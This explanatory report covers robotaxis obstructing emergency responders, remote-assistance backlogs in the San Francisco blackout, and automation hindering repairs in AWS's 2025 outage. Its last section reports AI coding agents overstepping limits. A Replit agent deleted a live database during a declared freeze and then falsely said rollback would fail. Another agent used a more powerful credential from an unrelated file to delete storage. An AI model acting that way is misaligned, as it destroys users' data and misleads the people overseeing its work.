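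Remote assistance is supposed to limit the harm when a driverless taxi stops in a bad place, but it takes time. Someone has to notice the problem, connect to the car, understand the scene through its cameras, and either get the car moving or let a responder take over. Remote assistants can also give wrong instructions. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin requested help and then illegally passed a stopped school bus because a remote assistant had wrongly told it that it could, according to a preliminary NTSB report described by the Texas Tribune.

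### Cars that drive into the scene

Robotaxis sometimes drive into emergency scenes. Matt Holmes, a battalion chief in Austin's fire department, told the council about a Waymo that entered a fire scene in October 2025. It backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water. Holmes said this compromised the firefighters' tactics and safety. The car presumably failed first to detect the scene, or at least its boundary. It is not clear from his account whether the car also failed to detect the hose or misclassified it as safe to cross.

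*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox filed with the regulator NHTSA, describes a clearer case of failed detection. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, where responders had not put out any cones. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed out, and the responders placed cones across two of the three lanes.

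The remote guidance seems to have worked in this case, and the problem was in what the car had detected beforehand. Zoox identified the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. Smoke may hide a fire engine from a car's cameras, but the smoke itself is a reason to slow down. The cones went up only after the car had left, so a car that relied on cones to recognise a closed road would have had none to detect. Early in an emergency, responders may not yet have had time to mark anything.

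Zoox recalled the software on all 105 affected cars and released an update on 15 July. Before the update, it had strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. The company said nobody had been injured and its review had found no other event of this kind. But one event among 105 cars doesn't tell us much about how often the problem would arise in a large fleet.

### Freeway work zones as a comparison

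At a fire, a robotaxi faces both an emergency and an altered road. Freeway work zones help separate the two because they alter the road without an emergency, and crews often plan the closures well in advance. If robotaxis handled work zones well but fire scenes badly, that would suggest the emergency itself is the problem.

Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis in June 2026, and its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 entries into freeway work zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, where the cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between marker cones into lanes under construction.

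Waymo said the May entries may have happened because the software failed to recognise the work zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Its wording allows for both causes. Better cameras would not prevent the second, because a car could recognise the cones correctly and still drive between them if the software treated something else on the road as the greater danger.

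Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June. The update improved the cars' recognition of work zones, gave work zones higher priority than other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also improved their response to emergency vehicles in possible work zones, which suggests that Waymo saw some overlap between the two problems.

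On 5 November, three Waymos drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which officers use their vehicles to slow or hold the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

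On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driverless operations on the state's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that the department called these operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered work zones. Before it can return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The company pointed out that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway service in its other markets and, in a comment quoted by Potter, called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to reconcile with 13 entries in the spring and three more in November, after two rounds of corrections.

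These cases suggest that a robotaxi can fail without an emergency, as happened at a planned closure marked with signs and cones. It can also fail when the road is unchanged. In the traffic break, the lanes and markings were the same as on any other day, and only the officers' driving indicated that the car should not pass. Similarly, when a school bus driver stops and puts out the stop arm, other drivers must wait, though the road itself hasn't changed. Austin's school district has issued at least 25 citations to Waymo for passing stopped buses. In all these cases, someone has temporarily replaced the usual rules, but the car keeps following the usual ones.

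Emergencies do seem to add their own difficulties. Smoke hides the scene, and responders improvise with gestures because they have had no time to put out signs. In the freeway work zones the cars mostly went where they shouldn't, whereas in Austin and Dallas the main complaint was that they would not move. This difference may partly reflect what gets reported, since a robotaxi stuck beside roadworks is unlikely to prompt a recall. But it also suggests that better recognition of cones and closed lanes would fix only part of the problem, because a car that recognises a fire scene still has to respond correctly to a firefighter waving it through.

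### Were the cars getting worse?

In March 2026, emergency officials from several cities met privately with NHTSA. WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* (2026), which draws on a recording of the meeting, reports that officials from San Francisco and Austin thought Waymo's performance was slipping. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, described "backsliding" on some things that had improved and said the cars were committing more traffic violations. A fire official called the cars a safety issue for both crews and victims. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, officials also complained that it could take up to three minutes to reach someone at Waymo.

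The officials see far more of these encounters than anyone else outside the companies, so their impression deserves some weight. But fleet growth alone could produce a similar impression. If a fleet doubles while each car becomes a third less likely to cause trouble, responders will still see a third more trouble than before. Carroll made a more specific claim, that old faults had come back. Software updates can cause this, because a change that makes a car more cautious about one hazard can make it behave worse around another. Checking whether this happened would require comparing similar encounters before and after each update, and the companies hold most of the records.

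The city's figures are inconclusive. By the end of April, Austin's public dashboard had 248 reports of driverless-car incidents dating back to 2023. These include collisions and stalled cars as well as failures to follow police directions, and the city does not independently verify them. More people may also have filed reports after the shooting drew attention to the issue.

There is better evidence that some repairs did not work. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had solved the problem. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, the agency found that most of the reported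 incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place. Together with the November work-zone entries, this shows that faults persisted after Waymo tried to fix them, but not that the cars were getting worse.

Waymo often answers criticism by citing its crash record. According to Potter, it claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers over its driverless miles. That would be a large benefit, but crash statistics leave out the problem responders complain about. A car that blocks an ambulance has usually not hit anything, so neither the incident nor any harm to the waiting patient is counted.

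### NHTSA's letter and what followed

On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to developers of driverless cars. NHTSA said it had identified a "clear pattern" of interference with responders over the previous several months. Cars had driven into active scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters, and some had failed to recognise basic signs of danger such as flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this failure a "functional insufficiency", which treats it as a shortcoming of the system. He noted that human drivers who get in responders' way can face fines or jail.

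The letter created no new obligations. It set no performance standard and named no company, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out. NHTSA also did not identify the incidents it had in mind, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), so outsiders can't check how many there were or how the agency judged them. The agency asked developers to bring solutions to meetings it would schedule by the end of the month, and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against any that did not address significant safety concerns.

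Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* treated Waymo as the letter's obvious target, and the company declined to comment. Axios also noted that NHTSA had not opened a safety investigation into the issue, although it often does for similar concerns. The letter can't have prompted Zoox's smoke recall. Zoox filed the recall eight days after the letter, but it had reported the event to NHTSA in June and had decided on the recall the day before Morrison wrote.

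Most federal work since then has been on rules that will take longer to arrive. NHTSA has begun drafting safety guidance for developers on subjects including interactions with emergency responders and remote assistance. The agency is also developing national competency standards for driverless cars and hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends, according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. In Congress, Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill on how driverless vehicles and emergency services should coordinate.

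As of December 2026, the solutions that developers offered at the meetings do not appear to be public. The most forceful measure since the letter is California's freeway order, which is justified mainly by problems in work zones. The order does not cover city streets, where Waymo's service continues and where the blockages in Austin and Dallas took place.

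## What happens when an emergency covers a whole city?

In Austin and Dallas, responders dealt with only a handful of stopped robotaxis. A blackout, flood or earthquake can affect hundreds at once, and all of them may need help from the same remote staff. The best-documented case is the San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025, because California's Public Utilities Commission asked both Waymo and the city for written accounts of it.

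### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, as Fortune reported. These were nearly a third of the San Francisco customers of PG&E, the utility company. Waymo (2026) says in its filing to the commission that the first traffic signals went dark at about noon. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, and it reports no notable trouble in the first few hours. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it can safely cross, and waits for the answer.

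At about 5 p.m., these requests rose far above their usual level. The assistants fell behind, and some cars waited at dark junctions until someone answered, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and started parking its cars or calling them back to its depots. It resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's police, fire and emergency departments, reports that a Waymo was already blocking traffic at the substation when the first fire crew arrived at 2:20 p.m. Firefighters had to move it so that other crews could get in. The backlog can't have caused this, since by Waymo's account the surge in requests came more than two hours later.

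An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. met a stalled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. City staff called Waymo's hotline for responders at 5:28, and called again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. At 5:43, dispatchers called about another Waymo, which was fully blocking Grant Avenue and holding up a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city had sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area 11 minutes before that call. Another crew had already reached the building, and a dispatcher was still on hold ten minutes after the call.

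Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call, which made headlines, lasted 53 minutes. The other 30 averaged about three and a half minutes, which is still a long time for a blocked fire engine. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

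Suspending the service did not clear the streets. Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, and returning cars presumably still had to cross dark junctions. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company had waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. PG&E's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Even so, an earlier suspension would probably have gone better, because cars can return more easily while the assistants are still keeping up.

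Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve the car manually. Some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

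Waymo said in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings. The true rate is lower, because congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops. Waymo hasn't published how many long stops its cars make on a normal Saturday, so nobody outside the company can say how much worse the blackout made things, but the city's records give a rough idea. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo had blocked a public transport vehicle.

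### How the queue builds up

Remote assistance can work well for hours and then fail quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose forty assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they clear 80 a minute. If 70 requests arrive each minute, most cars get an answer almost at once. If demand rises by about 70 per cent, to 120 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait five minutes while the assistants clear the requests ahead of it.

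The backlog can't grow forever, because cars that are waiting for help send no new requests. If the 120 requests a minute come from a fleet of 800 cars, each car needs help about once every seven minutes of driving. The backlog levels off when about 533 cars are driving, because they send 80 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can clear. The other 267 are stopped at any given moment, each for a little over three minutes. The backlog would reach 400 only in a much larger fleet, where new requests keep arriving at the same rate however many cars have stopped.

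Congestion makes this worse. A crowded junction is harder to judge through a car's cameras, so each request may take longer to answer. If the assistants in the example needed 45 seconds instead of 30, they could answer only 53 requests a minute. The queue would settle at about 444 stopped cars, each waiting more than eight minutes. A 50% increase in answering time would make each stop about two and a half times as long. Stopped cars also add to the congestion, which can lead to more requests.

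In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the robotaxis in pictures of the blackout were blocking other robotaxis. A human assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may tell a car to go while the car blocking it is still waiting its turn. Sorting the queue would help with this and would also let staff deal first with a car that is blocking an ambulance, even if the average wait stayed the same.

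Waymo told the hearing that it has about 70 remote assistants, but according to SFCTA it declined to give the ratio of assistants to cars. It also hasn't published how many requests came in that evening or how long each took to answer. Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and the backlog partly supports his view. But Waymo had also programmed the cars to wait for an answer, even in the middle of a street.

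### Did the cars lose contact with remote staff?

A disaster can increase the number of cars that need help while reducing the help available. If mobile networks fail, a car may be unable to send a request for help or receive a reply. Blocked roads keep recovery crews from reaching stalled cars, and some crew members may be unable to get to work.

Some of this did happen on 20 December. Waymo's own premises lost power, which is why the company had begun bringing cars back at about 3 p.m. City responders, who often have to move stalled robotaxis, were unusually busy. The 911 operators took about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58 per cent more. The remote assistants work in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, so a disaster in San Francisco can't cut off their power or keep them at home. But Bilal Mahmood, one of the city supervisors who called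 the hearing, objected to relying on operators in the Philippines during an emergency.

The claim that the cars lost contact with those assistants is speculation. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* cites people in the robotics and driverless-car industries who suspected that mobile service problems had hindered remote help. Smith raised the same possibility and labelled it as speculation. He also suggested that the cars might have rejected the assistants' recommendations, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests.

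Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. The company saw requests surge at about 5 p.m., so many were getting through and a complete loss of contact is unlikely, though some cars may have had poor reception. Poor sorting may also have contributed, since Waymo later told the city that it had set up a way to prioritise operational problems, but the company hasn't said so.

### What Waymo changed

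Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and says they worked well in smaller outages. By the end of January 2026, it had added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so that staff can act sooner. It had also added a way to mark a region as having a blackout and pass that information to its cars. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the March hearing that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote assistance at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

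Marking the region should help a great deal. Even if it only halved the requests in the invented example, the 800 cars would send 60 a minute and the forty assistants would keep up. But it also removes a human check, and Waymo's blog post mentions that police had to direct traffic by hand at some dark junctions. A car that treats every dark signal as a four-way stop, and now crosses more decisively, has to detect without human help that an officer is in charge.

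Waymo also gave its hotline dispatchers more training. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Cooper conceded the company "did not perform well" and said it now keeps a line of communication open during large events. The company would not tell the supervisors when it would have enough capacity to guarantee faster responses.

Later outages could have shown whether the software changes work. KQED's *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis* describes the 20 December blackout as the first of several around the holidays, and SFMTA mentions press reports of further stoppages on the following days. But Waymo does not appear to have published results from any outage in which its cars used the new information. Its cars may well handle the next blackout better, but so far the only evidence of that is the company's description of the change.

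### Other fleet-wide stoppages

A robotaxi fleet can also stop when nothing is wrong in the city. On the night of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure" and that a traffic officer put the number of cars at 100 or more. Some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads while traffic passed on both sides, and passengers called the police, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026).

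The cause is less certain. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in one car cited a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication failure was the most likely cause, but Baidu had not explained the outage when the article appeared. If he is right, hiring more remote staff would not have helped, because the cars could not have reached them. Wuhan's police had no disaster to deal with at the same time, and the same failure during a flood or a large fire would have been far more dangerous.

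In floods, Waymo has mostly stopped its fleet on purpose, after individual cars got into trouble. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio slowed for a flooded road but drove in, and the water swept it away. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis as a result. A month later, another empty car got stuck in a flooded street in Atlanta. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to prepare its cars for bad weather, but the company said the street had flooded before any alert went out, according to Carscoops. By 25 May, Waymo had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

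When a storm flooded San Francisco on 18 November, Waymo acted earlier than it had in the blackout. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company had tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another broke down elsewhere. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several cars causing traffic jams. Reducing the fleet looks like an improvement because fewer cars can get stuck. However, Waymo had time to prepare because the storm was forecast, which would not be the case in an earthquake.

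Heavy traffic alone can disable a fleet of robotaxis. After the Fourth of July fireworks in San Francisco, dozens of Waymo robotaxis got stuck near the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A remote assistant can't help a car with a flat battery. In a long blackout, cars could use up their charge in traffic while their charging depots have no electricity.

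Tesla (2026) has argued that its service is more robust, telling the commission that its cars completed all their rides during the December blackout without interruption. But those cars had human drivers aboard, as Electrek points out in *Tesla admits it still needs drivers and remote operators*. A driver who can see the junction doesn't have to wait for a remote assistant, so Tesla's record does not show how a driverless fleet would have coped.

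### Should operators have to prove that they are ready for an earthquake?

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argues that regulators would be "derelict" if they saw a company mishandle a blackout and did not demand some proof that it could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations after a catastrophic failure. Both say companies should meet extra permit conditions once their fleets exceed a certain size.

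San Francisco asked the commission for something similar. It wants companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies on the plans, and test them in joint exercises. It also wants data on where and for how long cars stop. Waymo had released its totals for the December blackout, but when the city made its request in February 2026, the city still could not see those details because Waymo claimed they were confidential. The city pointed out that an earthquake could cause gas leaks and fires while destroying roads that ambulances and evacuees need. In an earlier filing, SFMTA warned that vehicles police and firefighters can't move without a tow truck would do much more harm in such a disaster.

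Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking needed to address. It described the outage as a novel challenge, noted that its cars had recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases, and said it had already identified improvements. At the March hearing, it also cited data showing that its cars had 88 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers. If new requirements kept its cars off the road, people could be hurt in crashes that they would have avoided.

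That is a reason to design the requirements carefully, but it doesn't show that the fleet is ready for an earthquake. Waymo's main fix is to tell cars that signals are dark across a region. After an earthquake, cars might need help with rubble, damaged roads or crowds, and this information would not reduce those requests. It also would not help a car that had lost its connection.

Deciding what would count as proof is the hard part. An earlier version of SB 1246, a California bill on driverless cars, would have required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars need help. The invented example supports this objection, because the rule would require 267 assistants for its 800 cars. They could answer more than 500 requests a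 minute, far more than the fleet would send even in the blackout. But the request rate on ordinary days would also be a poor guide, because the assistants had kept up until the evening of 20 December. A regulator could instead ask for the highest request rate a company expects in a disaster, and for evidence of what its cars do when nobody answers.

Smith has argued the second point for years. He wants the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition, the stopped state a driverless car falls back on, to include a minimum standard. He thinks a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as less than fully driverless. A company could test this without an earthquake by cutting a car's connection on a test track and watching where it stops.

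California has not adopted an earthquake requirement so far. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), proposed in September, covers matters such as permits, exemptions and airports, and leaves the wider proceeding open. SB 1246, now law, lets local authorities fine a company up to $10,000 if its car obstructs responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Those fines come after a blockage, whereas Koopman and the city want evidence before the next disaster.

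## Does automation get in the way of engineers repairing an outage?

Large computing services repair many of their own faults. Software replaces failed machines, switches traffic away from equipment that seems faulty, and updates the records that tell other programs where to connect. During a serious outage, some of this software keeps running while engineers work on the same systems, and it can get in their way, as it did in Amazon's cloud outage of October 2025. It is harder to say whether AI agents do the same, because in the best-known cases the agent caused the problem and people repaired it afterwards.

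### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and databases to other businesses. Late on 19 October 2025, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in Northern Virginia. Many other AWS services there depend on DynamoDB, and the disruption lasted until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes it almost hour by hour, in Pacific time. The software involved was conventional automation following fixed rules, and nothing in the account suggests AI was involved.

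Before a program can use DynamoDB, it has to look up the service's address in the domain name system (DNS), which works like a phone book for computers. The machines behind that address change all the time, so AWS has software to keep the entry current. A planner regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three updaters, which AWS calls enactors, copy the latest plan into DNS, one address after another. They run independently in separate groups of data centres, so if one fails, the others can carry on.

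An updater checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in place. That night one updater passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the planner wrote many newer plans, and a second updater quickly applied one of them to every address. The second updater then began its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. At that moment the slow updater reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this left the address record empty.

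This happened at 11:48 p.m. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no updater could apply another plan, so the automation could not fix the error it had caused. Engineers had traced the outage to DNS by 12:38 a.m. By 1:15, temporary fixes had revived some internal tools they needed for the rest of the repair, and by 2:25 they had restored all the records.

Up to this point, automation had caused an emergency and people had fixed it. The rest of the outage is more relevant to emergencies that people are already handling, because other automated systems had to recover while engineers were working on them.

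The first was the system that manages the physical servers behind EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. A manager program holds a lease on each server, which it has to renew every few minutes by checking the server's state. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases expired while the database was down. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but a server without a lease could not start new ones. When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to re-establish leases across the region. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added more work to the queue.

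A hypothetical example shows how such a queue gets stuck. Suppose a manager can process 100 attempts a minute, and each attempt expires after ten minutes. If 500 servers are waiting, the manager finishes in five minutes. If 5,000 are waiting, it renews 1,000 leases in the first ten minutes, then the other 4,000 attempts expire and their servers send new ones. If the manager has to clear the expired attempts first, that takes another 40 minutes, and by then the new ones have expired too. The manager stays busy but renews no more leases. Unlike a robotaxi waiting at a dark junction, which sends no new requests, the waiting servers kept adding to the queue.

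AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several fixes, then at 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected managers, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again.

New virtual machines could now start, but another backlog delayed the network settings they needed to communicate. This disrupted AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines. A health-check system regularly tests those machines and withdraws any that seem unhealthy. It was bringing new machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so sound equipment sometimes failed its checks. The same equipment could pass one check and fail the next, so the software kept removing it from DNS and putting it back. This extra activity overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, which triggered automatic failover from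 one group of data centres to another. Failover took more working capacity out of service, and some customers no longer had enough machines to carry their traffic.

AWS dates the first of these connection errors to 5:30, two minutes after engineers got new machines starting again. Its monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36, engineers switched off automatic failover, all the healthy capacity came back into service, and the errors stopped. They switched failover back on at 2:09 p.m., shortly after EC2 recovered.

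For up to four hours, software had been withdrawing capacity that engineers were trying to restore, because it treated a side effect of the recovery as a fault. Unlike the agent in the payment example, it did not reverse any of the engineers' particular decisions, but the result for customers was much the same.

From 7:04 a.m., the failed health checks also caused automation to shut down virtual machines that Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, needed to operate. Replacements were still hard to start, so parts of Lambda ran short of capacity until 11:27. Separately, automation in Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired. It could not start the new ones, so the affected databases were stuck halfway through the change and customers could not query them. Engineers stopped that backlog from growing at 6:45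 but did not restore the last of the databases until 4:05 the next morning.

Failover is still useful when a few machines really are broken, because it moves customers off them before an engineer could. That is presumably why AWS turned it back on the same day. AWS plans to keep failover but limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when health checks fail. It also disabled the DNS planner and updaters worldwide until it could fix the race between them, and it is building tests of how the lease system recovers. AWS does not estimate how much sooner its customers would have recovered if engineers had switched failover off at 6:52.

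### What 189 incident reports can show

Amazon's outage shows that automation can interfere with a repair, but not how often this happens. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) draws on the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public reports on software incidents, which Courtney Nash heads. A search for terms such as "automation", "load balancer", "self-healing" and "retry storm" produced 459 candidates, of which 189 were included in the final analysis. The study coded the role automation played in each incident, such as contributing to the problem, helping to detect it, hindering the repair or being involved in the solution. People had to intervene to resolve 75 per cent of the incidents.

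That figure includes cases where a person intervened but automation did nothing to slow her down, such as when she restarted a crashed program, so it doesn't measure how often automation interfered with repairs. The study had a separate code for hindering the repair, but Nash's slides give no figure for it.

Even with that figure, the sample would be skewed by which outages get reported. When software replaces a faulty machine and no customer notices, nobody has much reason to publish a report, so most of automation's successes are missing. Suppose a company has 1,000 faults in a year, of which automation fixes 980 alone and engineers handle 20. If the company publishes reports on those 20 and on five of the others, people will have intervened in 80 per cent of the reports but only 2 per cent of the faults. Selecting reports by keyword also distorts the sample, because it includes outages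 in which a load balancer simply broke and misses ones in which automation got in the way but the author described it in other words.

The study does support the more modest conclusion that automation sometimes makes an incident worse and that engineers often have to finish the repair. Nash connects this to psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that more advanced automation can make the human operator's contribution more crucial.

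### Outages involving AI agents

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, failed for about 13 hours. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) places the failure in a region in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which summarises the newspaper's story, the agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment."

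Amazon denies that AI was the cause. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The company told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also stressed that only one service in one of its 39 regions had failed and that no customer had asked about it. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

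These accounts conflict less than the argument over them suggests. The permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment but not why it chose deletion as the solution, and Amazon's statement does not dispute that it made that choice. Orosz (2026), in *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*, holds the engineer responsible for not setting limits, but adds that agents can cause havoc in ways developers don't expect until it happens to them.

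Whoever was to blame, Kiro appears to have started the outage, possibly while attempting a repair. OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* quotes a senior AWS employee who said "the engineers let the AI resolve an issue without intervention." The employee was talking about two outages, one of which Amazon says never happened, so the remark may not describe this one. If it does, the engineers had left the repair to Kiro, and it did not interrupt a repair by anyone else.

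Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. The longest lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the phrase disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss them. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that it had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as unrelated to AI, and said its systems had let a user error have a broader impact than it should have.

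Here the AI gave wrong information and a person acted on it. Amazon does not say what the engineer was trying to do. The advice made a repair harder if she was already dealing with a fault, and helped start an incident if she was not. Outdated pages are especially dangerous during an outage because responders may have changed the system a lot since anyone last described it. An engineer who opens an old page can at least see its date, which an AI tool's answer may leave out.

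The case closest to a managed scene began without an emergency. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from the software company Replit that builds applications from plain-language instructions. He had explicitly told the agent that a freeze was in effect, meaning that nothing in the live system was to change. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, with its records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A freeze resembles a responder's instruction because it temporarily forbids what would normally be allowed.

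After causing the emergency, the agent made the recovery harder by wrongly reporting that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway and later said he should have challenged the agent's claims. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback, and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

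*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes two similar losses. In February 2026, a coding agent was moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club. It ran a command that destroys whatever an inventory file lists, but the file was out of date, and the command deleted the live database and its automatic backups. In April, an agent at PocketOS ran into a credential problem while working on a test system. It found a more powerful credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage holding both the live database and its backups. In both cases the hosting provider still had a copy that the agent could not reach.

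None of these five cases clearly shows an AI agent interfering with a repair that people had already started, though the retail incident might if Amazon disclosed more about it. The lack of clear cases is only weak evidence that such interference is rare. A deleted database is hard to hide, but an agent that delayed engineers by 20 minutes during an outage might appear only in an internal review, if anyone noticed.

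### How well do agents repair outages?

Companies have good reason to want agents in an outage. In *AI Agents for Incident Investigation*, a talk for engineers who run live services, Budichenko (2026) recommends them for gathering context, connecting signals and suggesting fixes, but warns that they also give bad advice and waste time. He is drawing on his own experience and gives no figures. To get figures, researchers have built test systems, broken them deliberately and let agents try to repair them.

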